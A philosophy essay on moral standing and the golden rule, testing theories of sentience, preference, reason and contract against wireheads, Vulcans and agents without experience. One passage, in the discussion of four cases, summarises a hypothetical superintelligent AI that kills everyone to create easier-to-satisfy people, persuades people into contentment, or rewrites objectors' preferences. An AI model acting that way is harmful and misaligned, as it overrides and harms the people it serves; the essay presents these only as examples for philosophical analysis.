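# Whose interests count: moral communion and agents whose preferences differ from ours

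## The question and four test cases

The golden rule is the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Many religious and philosophical traditions contain some version of it, and several modern moral theories start from the same idea that anyone who judges an act right should be ready to accept being on the receiving end of it. Arguments of this kind leave two questions open. Which beings must we take into account? And what do we owe to those beings when they want things we would hate to have?

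In daily life the second question rarely causes trouble. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, hunger and humiliation, so we can usually guess a neighbour's preferences well enough from our own. The guess goes wrong with a wirehead, a being whose pleasure comes directly from something like electrical stimulation of the brain and who wants nothing else. Suppose a woman loves ordinary life, even with its disappointments, and would be horrified to end up on the wire. If she follows the formula "do as you would be done by", she will keep everyone off the wire and unplug anyone already on it. A contented wirehead who follows the formula just as sincerely will connect everyone, including her. Both apply the rule correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions because each consults their own wishes.

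*What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead* (2013) points out that appeals to family, virtue or the meaning of life won't persuade someone who wants the wire more than any of these things. From the wirehead's point of view, something is wrong with the people who aren't connected.

### Standing, interests and preferences

A being has moral standing (also called moral status, moral considerability or moral patienthood) if others must consider its interests for its own sake. Suppose a technician leaves a wirehead connected only because its sister would grieve, or because casual cruelty on the ward might spread to other patients. Those may be good reasons, but they are for the sake of the sister and the other patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of Kant, who said we should avoid cruelty to animals because it could teach us to mistreat humans.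 An animal can get a good deal of protection from such reasons and still have no moral standing.

The same entry distinguishes two accounts of what standing requires. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, the pleasures and pains of a being with standing must be included in the total, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. Non-utilitarians hold that there are reasons to act for the being's sake that come before any calculation of the total and may conflict with it, and that whoever ignores these reasons wrongs that being in particular. So two people can agree that a wirehead has standing and still disagree about whether we may unplug it to power a hospital.

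We can have stronger reasons to help one being than another even if both have the same standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between saving a rabbit and saving an adult human. Someone might give both the same standing and still think the human's death far worse, simply because the human has more to lose.

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral principles and that others can hold to them. A being can have moral standing without being an agent, as a newborn baby does, since it can't yet follow a principle. Wireheads might be like the baby, or they might be able to pause, argue and keep promises; the definition of a wirehead is consistent with either. Behdadi, in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, treats agents as participants in the practices by which people hold one another responsible, and argues that we have some reason to ascribe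 a degree of agency to every being with standing. Even on that view, agency and standing are distinct concepts.

A preference is a state of favouring one outcome over another. It has a direction and, on some theories, a strength. An interest is whatever makes a being's life go better or worse for it. English blurs the two, but *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* distinguishes what is "in one's interests" from what one is "interested in". A smoker is interested in the next cigarette, though it may not be in his interests. Nobody disputes that the wirehead wants the current to stay on more than it wants anything else. Whether the current is in its interests depends on what makes a life go well, the same issue that Robert Nozick raised with his experience machine, a device that would feed its user convincing illusions of any life they chose. Someone who thinks only pleasure counts will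 say the wirehead's life is going very well, while someone who thinks a good life needs friendship or knowledge will say that the wirehead, though content, is missing nearly everything.

### The wirehead

The image goes back to a 1954 experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain regions of the brain would press a lever over and over to switch on the current. Larry Niven later wrote science fiction about people with the same kind of implant, who became commonly known as "wireheads".

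Philosophers usually bring up wireheads as an objection to the view that only good feeling has value. They argue that if this view were true, the best future would be one in which everyone is hooked up to a pleasure electrode, and that this conclusion is absurd. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay from the blog Qualia Computing, complains that people use this argument to end the conversation, and tries to make the best case for the other side. It defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time. It also acknowledges that, given electrodes, mice and some people will stimulate themselves as often and as intensely as they can, neglecting food and sleep. Other people feel compelled to use the electrode when they are suffering but can leave it alone when they already feel well.

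Defenders of engineered happiness object to the rat example for a different reason. *Wirehead Hedonism* calls the picture of electronically triggered bliss a "morally catastrophic misconception" of engineered happiness, since genetic changes could make our descendants happy while leaving them thoughtful and kind. That forecast may well be right, but the crude wirehead is still the better test here, because a blissful scientist who loves her children wants many of the things we want, and the golden rule works fairly well for her.

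We also stipulate that the wirehead enjoys the current and has a point of view of its own. Enjoyment can't be assumed because, as *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* notes, the real experiments may have stimulated desire instead of pleasure, which would leave an animal craving more of something it didn't enjoy. The second stipulation is needed because AI researchers use "wireheading" for a machine that tampers with its own reward signal, and such a machine might experience nothing at all. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* illustrates this with an electrical switch whose two positions are labelled "pleasure" and "pain". If a satisfied reward function were enough for happiness, flicking the switch to "pleasure" would do some good in the world, which is hard to believe. The wirehead in the cases that follow does have experiences, and it would lose something if the current stopped.

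### Changing places

Role reversal means imagining oneself in the position of the person affected, and people do this either with their own preferences or with the other's. If the woman who loves ordinary life keeps her own preferences when she imagines being on the wire, she imagines a kind of prison. If she takes on the wirehead's preferences, she imagines someone who very much wants to be left alone. The wirehead faces the same choice when it thinks about her. If it keeps its own preferences, it sees a life of deprivation, and if it takes on hers, it sees a person who would fight to stay off the wire.

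Applying the golden rule with the other's preferences in place of our own removes the clash with which we began, because each would then leave the other in peace. This repair seems obvious, but it assumes that the other already has preferences. It is unclear how to apply it when our act will determine what the other wants, or whether the other will exist.

Universalisability is a more formal requirement. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case with the same general features, whoever occupies which role. The woman can't hold that connecting her is wrong and connecting her neighbour is fine unless she can point to some difference other than which of them is her. This rules out special pleading, but it doesn't fix which features count. "Never leave anyone on a wire" and "never force on anyone a life they do not want" both satisfy the requirement,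 though a person who acts on the first will empty the wirehead colony and a person who acts on the second will leave it running.

### Moral communion

A moral communion here means the group of beings among whom a moral principle should hold, so that each must take the others into account. The phrase has no settled meaning in secular moral philosophy, but it occurs in nineteenth-century theology. *Christian Ethics*, by the German theologian Adolf Wuttke, which appeared in English in 1873, uses it for the shared life that moral conduct brings about, and discusses the family, society, church and state under that heading. According to a section of that work, *The Community-Life as a Moral Subject*, people form a moral community only when they have a common consciousness and a common moral purpose. The wireheads share no purpose with us, so that standard would rule out a communion between us by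 definition, without any argument. The sense used here therefore doesn't require a shared purpose.

Secular writers nearly always say "moral community" instead, but they mean different things by it. Warren (1996; first published 1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, means the set of beings with full and equal moral rights. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, means all those to whom we have moral duties, and argues that there are quintillions of them, including invertebrates and some artificial intelligences. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Animal Liberation and the Moral Community* (2017) cover both senses by distinguishing an immediate community, whose members we should treat as having equal worth, from an extended one, whose members we must at least take into account. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Moral Community* defines the community to include anything regarded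 as a moral agent or as having moral worth, which groups the people who have duties with the beings who benefit from them.

The phrase covers three questions: whom we must consider, who must obey the principle, and who must be able to accept it.

The principle "do not cut off another's current" protects wireheads, but it binds only those who have access to the plug and understand enough to follow a rule, a group that may not include a single wirehead. Moral theories disagree about whether anyone has to be able to accept the principle, and who. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, gives a demanding answer. He thinks Kant's wording of the test misleads people into supposing that each of them could run it privately. In his version, every participant has to adopt the perspective of all the others and ask whether everyone could will the norm from where they stand. This is hard to apply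 to wireheads, because it is unclear how a being with no interest in deliberation would take part, or who may speak for it if it doesn't.

Mixing these questions up produces bad arguments. Someone might argue that we needn't consider wireheads because they will never keep their side of any bargain. That reason bears on whether they can obey. The conclusion also requires the premise that only those who can keep bargains have standing, which would exclude the newborn baby too.

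### The four cases

Wireheads can come into a moral problem in several ways.

- Case A: A community of contented wireheads already exists. Machines feed them and maintain the current, they cost us nothing, and every one of them would refuse to leave. We could disconnect them.
- Case B: Wireheads will exist in two centuries whatever we do. They will need some resource, say the fuel for their generators, and we can either save it for them or spend it on ourselves.
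- Case C: Our choice decides whether the next population consists of wireheads or of people like us. Nobody alive today dies or goes onto the wire under either option.
- Case D: A living person does not want the wire. We could convert her against her will, and afterwards she would be glad of it and refuse to go back.

In Case A the wireheads already have their preferences when we act, and disconnecting them would override those preferences. In Case B the preferences come later, but they don't depend on our choice either, and distance in time seems no better a reason for ignoring someone than distance in space. However, we would be withholding help in Case B rather than interfering, as we would in Case A, and many philosophers think the reason to aid a being is weaker than the reason not to interfere with it. One could therefore coherently think that we must never disconnect the wireheads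 in Case A but may burn much of the fuel in Case B.

In Case C, the preferences are no longer fixed. Whether we choose people like us or wireheads, nobody will exist who misses the other way of life. To follow a rule of satisfying the preferences of those affected, we must first determine who they are, and here that depends on what we do.

Cases A and D both include a happy wirehead, but in Case D the wirehead exists only if we act, and the person who exists beforehand says no. If we leave her alone, she never comes to feel that later gladness, and nobody is left wishing for it.

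Published discussions often fail to separate these cases. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) starts from a question posted to an online utilitarian forum three years earlier, which asked whether it would be easier to match people's preferences to the universe by changing the preferences. Dai then imagines a superintelligent AI that scores each possible history of the world by adding up how well it satisfies everyone who exists in that history. Such an AI might kill everyone alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or it might persuade us to be content with things as they are. The first plan is Case C with a massacre added, and readers who object to it may be objecting only to the massacre. The second is close to Case D, with persuasion in place of force. *Welcome to Heaven*, which argues in favour of bliss, also combines two separate claims.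 It says that anyone who would rather keep an environment to play in is using up resources that could sustain more blissful creatures, which is a claim about whom to bring into existence. It then adds that an AI can simply modify the preferences of those who object, which is a claim about what we may do to people who already exist.

Case A can also become the reverse of Case D. Suppose the disconnected wireheads would thank us for their release after a hard month. Then we would have changed unwilling beings into beings who approve of the change, as the converters do in Case D. Anyone who thinks later gratitude justifies taking people off the wire needs a reason to deny that it also justifies putting them on.

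## What gives a being moral standing

All four cases assume that a wirehead's interests could count for its own sake, and that assumption needs an argument. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. Their theories mostly give the same results for healthy adult humans, but different results for other kinds of mind.

A wirehead feels a great deal but may have almost no plans. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes a nearly opposite mind, the philosophical Vulcan, which consciously perceives, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. (The Vulcans of *Star Trek* do have some feelings, which they have learned to control.) A third kind of being has goals but no experience at all, though it might run a laboratory very competently. Philosophers call such a being a zombie if it otherwise resembles a human.

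### Feeling

The most popular basis for moral standing is sentience, which here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *A Utilitarian View*, an extract from a 1789 book, Bentham argues for it by ruling out reason and speech. A full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby and communicates better, so anyone who gives the baby standing can't base it on either ability. Bentham thinks that even if babies were cleverer than horses, the question that matters would still be "Can they suffer?" He begins, though, by asking which beings are "susceptible of happiness". A wirehead engineered never to suffer certainly is, even though the literal answer to "Can they suffer?" would be no.

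Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that a being has moral standing only if it has interests, and that it has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Anything that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. Singer adds the principle of equal consideration of interests, which is that we should give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A wirehead's toothache therefore counts as much as that of the woman who loves ordinary life, if it hurts as much.

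Standing of this kind may protect a being less than one would expect. Bentham saw no objection to killing animals for food, because they don't anticipate the future as we do and are "never the worse for being dead". A wirehead may not think about the future either. If Bentham was right, we could kill it painlessly without harming it. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, can reply that the wirehead loses years of pleasure whether or not it was looking forward to them.

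Vulcans, who are conscious but have no feelings, are the main counterexample to the sentience view. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five to save one ordinary human. To support these judgments, he asks about people whose feelings are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why removing the last trace of feeling would make such a huge difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, we would have to rank existing people by the strength of their emotions. The dilemma is uncomfortable, but similar reasoning may also count against Chalmers's own inclination to think that consciousness makes the difference between us and zombies, since experience could also fade gradually until none is left.

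Declan Smithies denies that Vulcans have moral standing. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, he suggests that we are confusing standing with a looser kind of moral significance. Destroying a rainforest for a shorter commute would also be monstrous, yet the rainforest matters only because of the beings whose lives it affects. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that the Vulcan's death would affect nobody else, and killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human.

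Smithies doesn't want to rest his case on intuitions anyway. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has standing only if its life can go better or worse for it.
2. A being's life can go better or worse for it only if it wants something for its own sake.
3. Wanting something for its own sake always gives a being some reason to act.
4. A disposition to act, with no positive or negative feeling behind it, gives no such reason.
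5. So a being that never feels positively or negatively about anything has no standing.

Smithies supports premise 2 by imagining the Blob, a conscious creature that drifts along the sea floor. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it is indifferent to them and to its own survival, so we can't do it a favour by moving something red closer. For premise 4, he borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want music or news, and silence doesn't bother him, so it is hard to see what reason his disposition gives him to turn on a radio.

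Chalmers thinks that Vulcans are nothing like the man with the radios, because a Vulcan might judge that advancing science is important and work at it for that reason. Smithies answers that such a judgment can only pass on whatever justification it already has, so the original reason must come from somewhere else. But Chalmers points out that one could raise the same regress about justified beliefs in mathematics, and few people conclude that those beliefs need feelings to support them.

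That seems a good answer to the regress. Chalmers has more trouble explaining why consciousness should matter so much if feeling doesn't. He allows that zombies could have the same unfelt desires as Vulcans, but he thinks such desires are enough for standing only in a conscious creature. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. Smithies objects that an earlier version of this idea assumes what it needs to explain.

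A commenter on *LessWrong*, in *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, further objects that a Vulcan needn't be humanlike and could be as simple as a shrimp. The commenter compares such a creature to existing video game characters, which is a poor comparison if those characters aren't conscious. Still, killing a shrimp-like Vulcan is much less obviously monstrous than killing a humanlike one, perhaps because we are responding to the humanlike Vulcan's sophisticated thought. Chalmers partly agrees. He is attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial standing, but that full standing requires conscious thought. He is unsure about creatures that have only simple sensations.

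Everyone in this dispute accepts that the contented wirehead has standing. The disagreement matters more in practice for AI. Chalmers thinks we may build conscious systems before we build any that feel pleasure or pain. On Smithies's view we could treat those systems as tools, but on Chalmers's view that might be a moral catastrophe.

### Wanting without feeling

If unfelt desires can matter in a Vulcan, an agent may not need to be conscious at all to have moral standing. The researcher Carl Shulman puts desires ahead of consciousness. In an interview discussed in *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, he expects vast numbers of AIs that are smarter than us and have preferences about how the world goes. He thinks we should pay attention to them for that reason, and he makes the case without saying that they will be conscious. Shelly Kagan holds that either sentience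 or agency is enough for standing.

Most people think it wrong to break a promise to a friend, even if she will never find out or feel any worse for it. It seems wrong because it goes against what she wants. By this argument, if a being without experience can also want things, going against its wishes is wrong for the same reason.

A critic will reply that the friend is conscious, even if she doesn't feel this particular wrong, and that her wishes may matter because they belong to someone who has experiences. To test this, Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, and he thinks we should save the human. He then imagines a choice between saving a whole planet of zombies and saving one conscious chicken. His intuitions about this case are unclear, and he reports that other people's are widely divided. Someone certain that unfelt goals count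 for nothing would easily choose to save the chicken.

The preference view may also include too much. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, which Smithies discusses, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Zombies have desires in that sense, and a chess program comes close. Supporters can require more, such as stable goals, memory and the ability to revise a plan, but they then need to explain why a more elaborate disposition matters morally when a simple one doesn't.

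Shulman expects AI to help us understand what causes humans and machines to talk about consciousness, and he thinks this will solve the problem well enough for practical purposes. Meanwhile, he says, we should be troubled if beings are working against their will or deeply regret their existence, whatever we think about consciousness. But he may be taking for granted something critics deny, that regret would be bad for an agent that feels nothing. We know from our own case what regret feels like, but in such an agent "regret" would be a state that makes it say it would rather not exist and act accordingly.

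In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether a being must have a welfare to have standing, and points out that not all our obligations to people seem to aim at promoting their welfare. He takes up Quinn's distinction between a morality of humanity, which concerns kindness and beneficence, and a morality of respect. This may allow a middle position, in which we owe an agent without experience some respect for its will even if nothing we did could benefit it. If such agents took the place of the wireheads, they could have a claim against our disconnecting them in Case A but no claim on our fuel in Case B.

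### Reason

Kant held that beings have moral standing because of their rational nature, the capacity to set ends for oneself through practical reasoning. On one common reading, he argues that the things we pursue have value only because someone has chosen to pursue them, so their value is conditional on the chooser. If the chooser's value were also conditional, nothing would support the value of anything else, so we must treat rational beings as ends in themselves. Kant thought we may treat beings without this capacity merely as means.

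Vulcans pass this test easily. An agent without experience might pass it too, if something can reason and choose without being conscious. A wirehead is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferring something from valuing it, which involves thinking of it as good and worth defending. A wirehead that has considered other lives and can explain why it chose this one is setting an end, even though it has only one. If it merely wants the current and can't question that desire, then on Kant's view it has no standing of its own, however intense its pleasure.

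The view that moral standing requires the ability to reason seems to exclude Bentham's example of a baby, as well as people with severe cognitive disabilities. Defenders usually reply that babies have the potential to reason. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president has no claim to command the army. Defenders answer that potential sometimes matters, since we give extra lessons to children who could become musicians and act as trustees for the adults that children will become. But an appeal to potential doesn't cover people whose disability is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes other replies, such as grounding standing in attributes that more humans share, or granting it by "courtesy" or "proxy".

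The appeal to potential has an odd result for wireheads. Suppose a wirehead can't reason while the current is on but would recover within a month after the current stopped. Its potential would then give it standing. If we should act as trustees for the reasoner it could become, we would also have some reason to switch off the current.

### Life, species and relationships

Kenneth Goodpaster's *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) argues that every living thing has moral standing, because anything with needs of its own can be benefited or harmed, and anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves consideration. On this view, a tree qualifies because it needs water whether or not it can feel thirst. Goodpaster adds that pleasure and pain are biological adaptations that help animals stay alive, so it is strange to treat them as what matters and life as merely the background. Pleasure can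 fail at that job, as when an animal neglects its food because a wire stimulates pleasure in its brain. But the fact that a capacity such as pleasure or parental love evolved to serve survival doesn't show that survival is more valuable.

Critics object that on this view we would have to consider bacteria every time we wash our hands. Goodpaster answers by separating whether a being deserves consideration from how much weight it gets, which could be tiny. This is consistent, but most decisions would then depend on a theory of weight that we don't yet have. The view also includes moss but excludes a thinking machine, because the machine isn't alive. It gives the wirehead standing, but may imply that the wirehead has interests it doesn't recognise, such as an interest in healthy functioning off the wire.

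Other philosophers give moral standing to every member of the human species. This covers babies and people with severe disabilities without raising the standing of most animals. But if there were a species of intelligent Martians, some of whom had equally severe disabilities, it would seem arbitrary to protect the disabled humans and not the disabled Martians. One can avoid this by giving standing to members of any cognitively sophisticated species. Jeff McMahan's Superchimps example is a problem for this view. If some chimpanzees received cognitive enhancements and came to outnumber the ordinary ones, the norm for the species would change, and an ordinary chimpanzee would gain standing even though it was no different from before.

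The wireheads in Case B will live two centuries from now. If species membership depends on the ability to interbreed, then whether they count as human could depend on whether they could still have children with people like us. That seems irrelevant to whether we should save any fuel for them.

Relationships are another possible source of moral standing. A parent has an especially strong reason to protect her own child, and Robert Nozick and others suggest that members of a species may have special reasons to protect one another. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full standing. But standing should give reasons to everyone. If a baby's protection comes only from its relationship to other humans, a visiting Martian has no reason not to kill it. Some defenders, perhaps including Quinn, can accept this and say that they are explaining a strong right that humans have against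 each other, not moral standing as such. On that account, a wirehead's sister has a reason to leave the current on, but a stranger with no connection to the wirehead would need a different reason.

The main proposals sort the test beings as follows.

| Ground of standing | Contented wirehead | Vulcan | Agent without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for good or bad feelings | Yes | No | No |
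| Any kind of consciousness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferences or goals, felt or unfelt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rational nature | If it can reflect on its ends | Yes | If reasoning doesn't require consciousness |
| Being alive | Yes | If it is an organism | Not if it is a machine |
| Sophisticated species | If it is still human | If its species qualifies | Not if it is a machine |
| Relationship | Depends on its ties | Depends on its ties | Depends on its ties |

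### When their preferences differ from ours

None of these conditions requires a being to want any particular thing. Even Smithies, who thinks only a being with desires can have standing, doesn't require the desires to be sensible or familiar. The Blob lacks standing because it cares about nothing, whereas the wirehead does care about something, even if many of us find it pointless.

A being's moral standing should not depend on whether it wants roughly what we want. If we adopted that condition, universalisability would require us to accept it when we change places, and wireheads who followed it could ignore us. It would also exclude human hermits and ascetics. And it confuses whether a being's interests count with what those interests are. We need to know what a wirehead wants in order to treat it well, and we would have no reason to find out if its unusual wants had already excluded it.

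Preferences can still affect standing indirectly. If standing depends on agency, a wirehead that wants only the current might gradually lose the ability to plan, and its standing with it. Some philosophers would lower its standing before it lost that ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson thinks that of two beings with the same capacity, one that uses it has higher standing than one that never does. A wirehead that could deliberate but never does would then have lower standing than one that sometimes does.

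Preferences also matter on some views that base moral standing on relationships. Elizabeth Anderson holds that a being can have rights against us only if we and it can accommodate each other. A rat may be unable to live on such terms with most humans but able to do so with people who love rats. A wirehead that left everyone alone would be easy to accommodate, but one that wanted to connect the whole world might not be. The problem would be what it did to others, and a creature with ordinary tastes could cause the same problem.

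Finally, what a being wants may affect how much we can benefit it. On some theories of welfare, getting what you want is good for you only if the thing is worth wanting. A philosopher who accepts such a theory might think keeping the current on does the wirehead little good, but it would still be wrong to torture the wirehead.

### Equal or graded standing

Even if the wirehead has standing, it doesn't follow that its interests have the same weight as ours. *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan's overview of his book *How to Count Animals*, uses "unitarianism" for the view that every being with standing has the same status. The best-known example is Singer's principle, which gives similar pains the same weight whether a person or a mouse feels them. Kagan instead defends a hierarchy, with people above animals and some animals above others.

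Kagan argues that animals count for less than we do because the features that give beings standing come in degrees and, unless something special prevents it, we should expect a being with more of those features to count for more. He still thinks animals count for far more than we generally admit, and he does not mean his argument to excuse the way people treat them now, which he calls a moral horror.

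Unitarians can allow for a person's greater loss, as in the earlier choice between a rabbit and a human, but they disagree with Kagan when the losses are equal. Suppose a wirehead has a status of 0.8 and the woman who loves ordinary life has a status of 1. For Singer, a pain of ten units counts as ten in either of them, but in a simple version of the hierarchy it counts as only eight in the wirehead. Suppose also that death would deprive the wirehead of twenty units of future good and the woman of a hundred. The woman's loss compares to the wirehead's as 100 to 20 for Singer, but as 100 to 16 under the hierarchy. Critics object that the hierarchy counts the woman's richer capacities twice, because they make her death a greater loss and also raise her status.

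Kagan can reply that the size of a loss is separate from the status of the one who suffers it, since two beings could have the same pain at stake and still differ in status. That answers the charge of double counting, but anyone who thinks the same pain matters equally whoever feels it still has little reason to change their mind.

The wirehead is also hard to place in Kagan's hierarchy. It may have more feeling than we do and much less agency, and Kagan's premises don't determine how to weigh one against the other. If feeling counts for enough, the wirehead could be one of the "superior beings" that Kagan accepts are possible, with a higher status than ours. If agency counts for more, it will probably rank below us. A wirehead that could have been a person may regain some status, because Kagan thinks a being's status is somewhat higher if it could have been a person.

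Kagan's biggest worry is that ordinary people also differ in their capacities, so his argument seems to imply that some of us count for slightly more than others. His preferred solution is to choose moral rules that creatures with our limitations could follow. We would make too many mistakes with a finely graded scale, so the best rules will probably contain no more than about half a dozen levels, with all normal adults on the same one. The rules would allow exceptions for clear cases, so if a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began writing poetry, we should treat it as a person.

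This gives nearly everyone the result they want but, surprisingly, it makes people equals partly because we are bad at measuring the differences between them. Kagan doubts that even a system with two or three times as many levels would put normal adults at different levels, but the number of levels still depends on facts about those who apply the rules rather than those the rules protect.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that properties such as sentience come in degrees, so any view with a cut-off must justify the degree it requires as well as the property. Unitarians, who hold that everyone past the cut-off counts equally, still have to say how much feeling is enough. A sliding scale avoids the sudden jump in moral status, but if it is based on intelligence, it implies that cleverer people have a stronger right not to be killed.

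### When we don't know who has standing

Because so many theories are still in dispute, we often have to act without knowing whether a being has standing. Sometimes we also lack facts about the being itself. In a real colony of wireheads, we would have to find out whether they enjoyed the current or only craved it, since neuroscientists whom Chalmers cites argue that wanting and liking depend on different systems. If the colonists felt only craving, they would still have standing on Smithies's view, because he counts felt desire among the experiences that matter. But we would have much less reason to think the current was good for them.

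In other cases, we could know everything about a being's mind and still be unsure whether it has moral standing. A Vulcan by definition feels no pain, and Chalmers and Smithies disagree about whether it matters morally.

One response is to give a being weight in proportion to the chance that it has standing. Chalmers is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he would save the planet of zombies and let the chicken die because he isn't certain enough to risk a huge moral disaster. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken, a planet of eight billion zombies has the same expected weight as eight million chickens.

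Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) develops a general policy from this kind of reasoning. Sebo argues that if there is a realistic chance, given the evidence, that a being matters, we should give its interests at least some consideration, and that how much depends partly on how likely it is to matter. People who accept different theories can then agree on what to do. Someone who thinks that only feeling matters can still be careful with an agent that has goals but no experience, because that view might be wrong.

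In this calculation, very large numbers of beings can outweigh everything else even when each is very unlikely to matter. If we ignore chances below some level, we need to justify that level. The calculation also assumes that we can put the value of an unfelt goal and a felt pleasure on one scale, although the theories that recognise them have no common unit.

Caution can also have serious drawbacks. Shulman points out that a strong precautionary principle for existing AI systems would seem to ban AI research as we know it, because developers constantly create and destroy copies of these models. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* draws the same conclusion from a proposal by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say we should avoid creating AI systems whose standing is unclear and build only those that clearly aren't conscious or that clearly deserve moral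 consideration.

A rule about what to create could help with a choice like the one in Case C. If one of the possible populations consisted of agents without experience, we could decide not to create them until we understood their standing better. The rule doesn't help with Case A, where the beings already exist and their standing may be unclear when we decide whether to unplug them.

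## Standing through agreement and reciprocity

Another tradition bases moral claims on what beings can do with one another, rather than on feeling, wanting or reasoning, which a being could do alone. Beings can strike bargains, justify themselves to each other and answer for how they have behaved. A wirehead may do none of these things, however much it feels, so on some theories in this tradition we would owe it very little.

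### Hume's weak creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that rules of justice, by which he mostly means rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. He tests this by imagining different circumstances. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would claim anything as their own. After a shipwreck the rules lapse too, and people may seize whatever keeps them alive. We need justice because we live between these extremes, with limited goods and limited generosity.

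Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but justice wouldn't restrain us at all, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Taking things from them would never cause us any trouble, so a rule against it would be useless.

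Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals, and it is close to our situation with the wireheads in Case A. A gentle person wouldn't torture them, but one who thinks life on the wire is a misfortune might disconnect them out of compassion. Without rights, the wireheads would have no grounds for refusing. This is a serious problem when a being's preferences differ from ours, because our kindness tends to follow our own idea of a good life. In Case B, fuel is scarce, so rules of justice would be useful, but we will be dead before the wireheads can resent us for burning it, and they would have to rely on our sympathy for strangers two centuries away.

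Hume adds that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position toward the Indians, and to throw off justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. On his theory, though, their only mistake about justice could be underestimating the people they were robbing. If their victims really had been helpless, the Europeans would have owed them only kindness, whereas most people now think that helplessness makes robbery worse. Hume does expect justice to spread as families join into societies and societies begin to trade, but only as far as it is useful.

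### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) develops in detail the idea of morality as a bargain for mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* presents it as an answer to the sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral. An appeal to sympathy wouldn't move such a sceptic, so Gauthier assumes that the parties to the bargain take no interest in one another's welfare.

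Gauthier starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but each would gain even more by accepting help and then staying at home. If both reason this way, neither gets any help. His solution is for each to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with people disposed to do the same. Constrained maximisers give up some chances to cheat, but others will work with them. This solution works only if people can tell fairly reliably who will keep their word, and a very good liar might still do better by cheating.

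The parties also need a fair starting point. They know their own talents and possessions, so a strong farmer might seize his neighbour's land and then offer to sell half of it back. Gauthier rules this out with his Lockean proviso, which forbids us to make others worse off except where we must do so to avoid becoming worse off ourselves. "Worse off" means worse off than if the other party had been absent. Lehning (1990) stresses in *Right Constraints?* that the proviso doesn't forbid merely failing to make someone better off. Gauthier includes it because he thinks people are unlikely to keep a bargain that began with coercion.

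The last step is to divide the gains. Each party compares the most it could get from cooperation with what it would get without a deal. Its relative concession is the share of that difference it gives up, and the parties should choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose a farmer would get 10 units without a deal and 50 from the farmer's best possible deal, while the figures for a miller are 20 and 100. They can choose among three agreements.

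| Agreement | Farmer gets | Miller gets | Farmer's concession | Miller's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 20 | 84 | 75% | 20% |

They should choose the second, since nobody concedes more than half. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing this as a bargain between maximisers and instead described the parties as cooperators who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Among such outcomes, they choose the one that gives the largest possible share of the potential gain to whoever gets the smallest share. In this example the answer is the same. *A Society of Individuals* (2016) defends this account of rationality against the orthodox view that rational people maximise.

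The method works well with unfamiliar preferences. The percentages don't require a common unit for a wirehead's pleasure and a miller's income, and the parties don't have to approve of each other's goals. A wirehead that could do an hour of bookkeeping a day in exchange for its electric current would be a good partner.

The wireheads in Case A do no bookkeeping, so we could gain nothing by cooperating with them and have no reason to bargain. Gauthier's proviso doesn't protect them either, even though disconnecting them would make them worse off and we don't need to do it. He justifies the proviso as a condition of cooperation, and we have no cooperation with the wireheads to protect. His theory would therefore allow us to take their machines for scrap if we wanted them.

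Philosophers have raised the same objection on behalf of animals and people with severe disabilities. Eggers, in *Applied Ethics*, corrects one version of it by pointing out that Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical, so a coma patient or a small child isn't excluded simply for being unable to give express consent. This is right, but it doesn't help the wirehead, which is excluded because it has nothing to offer.

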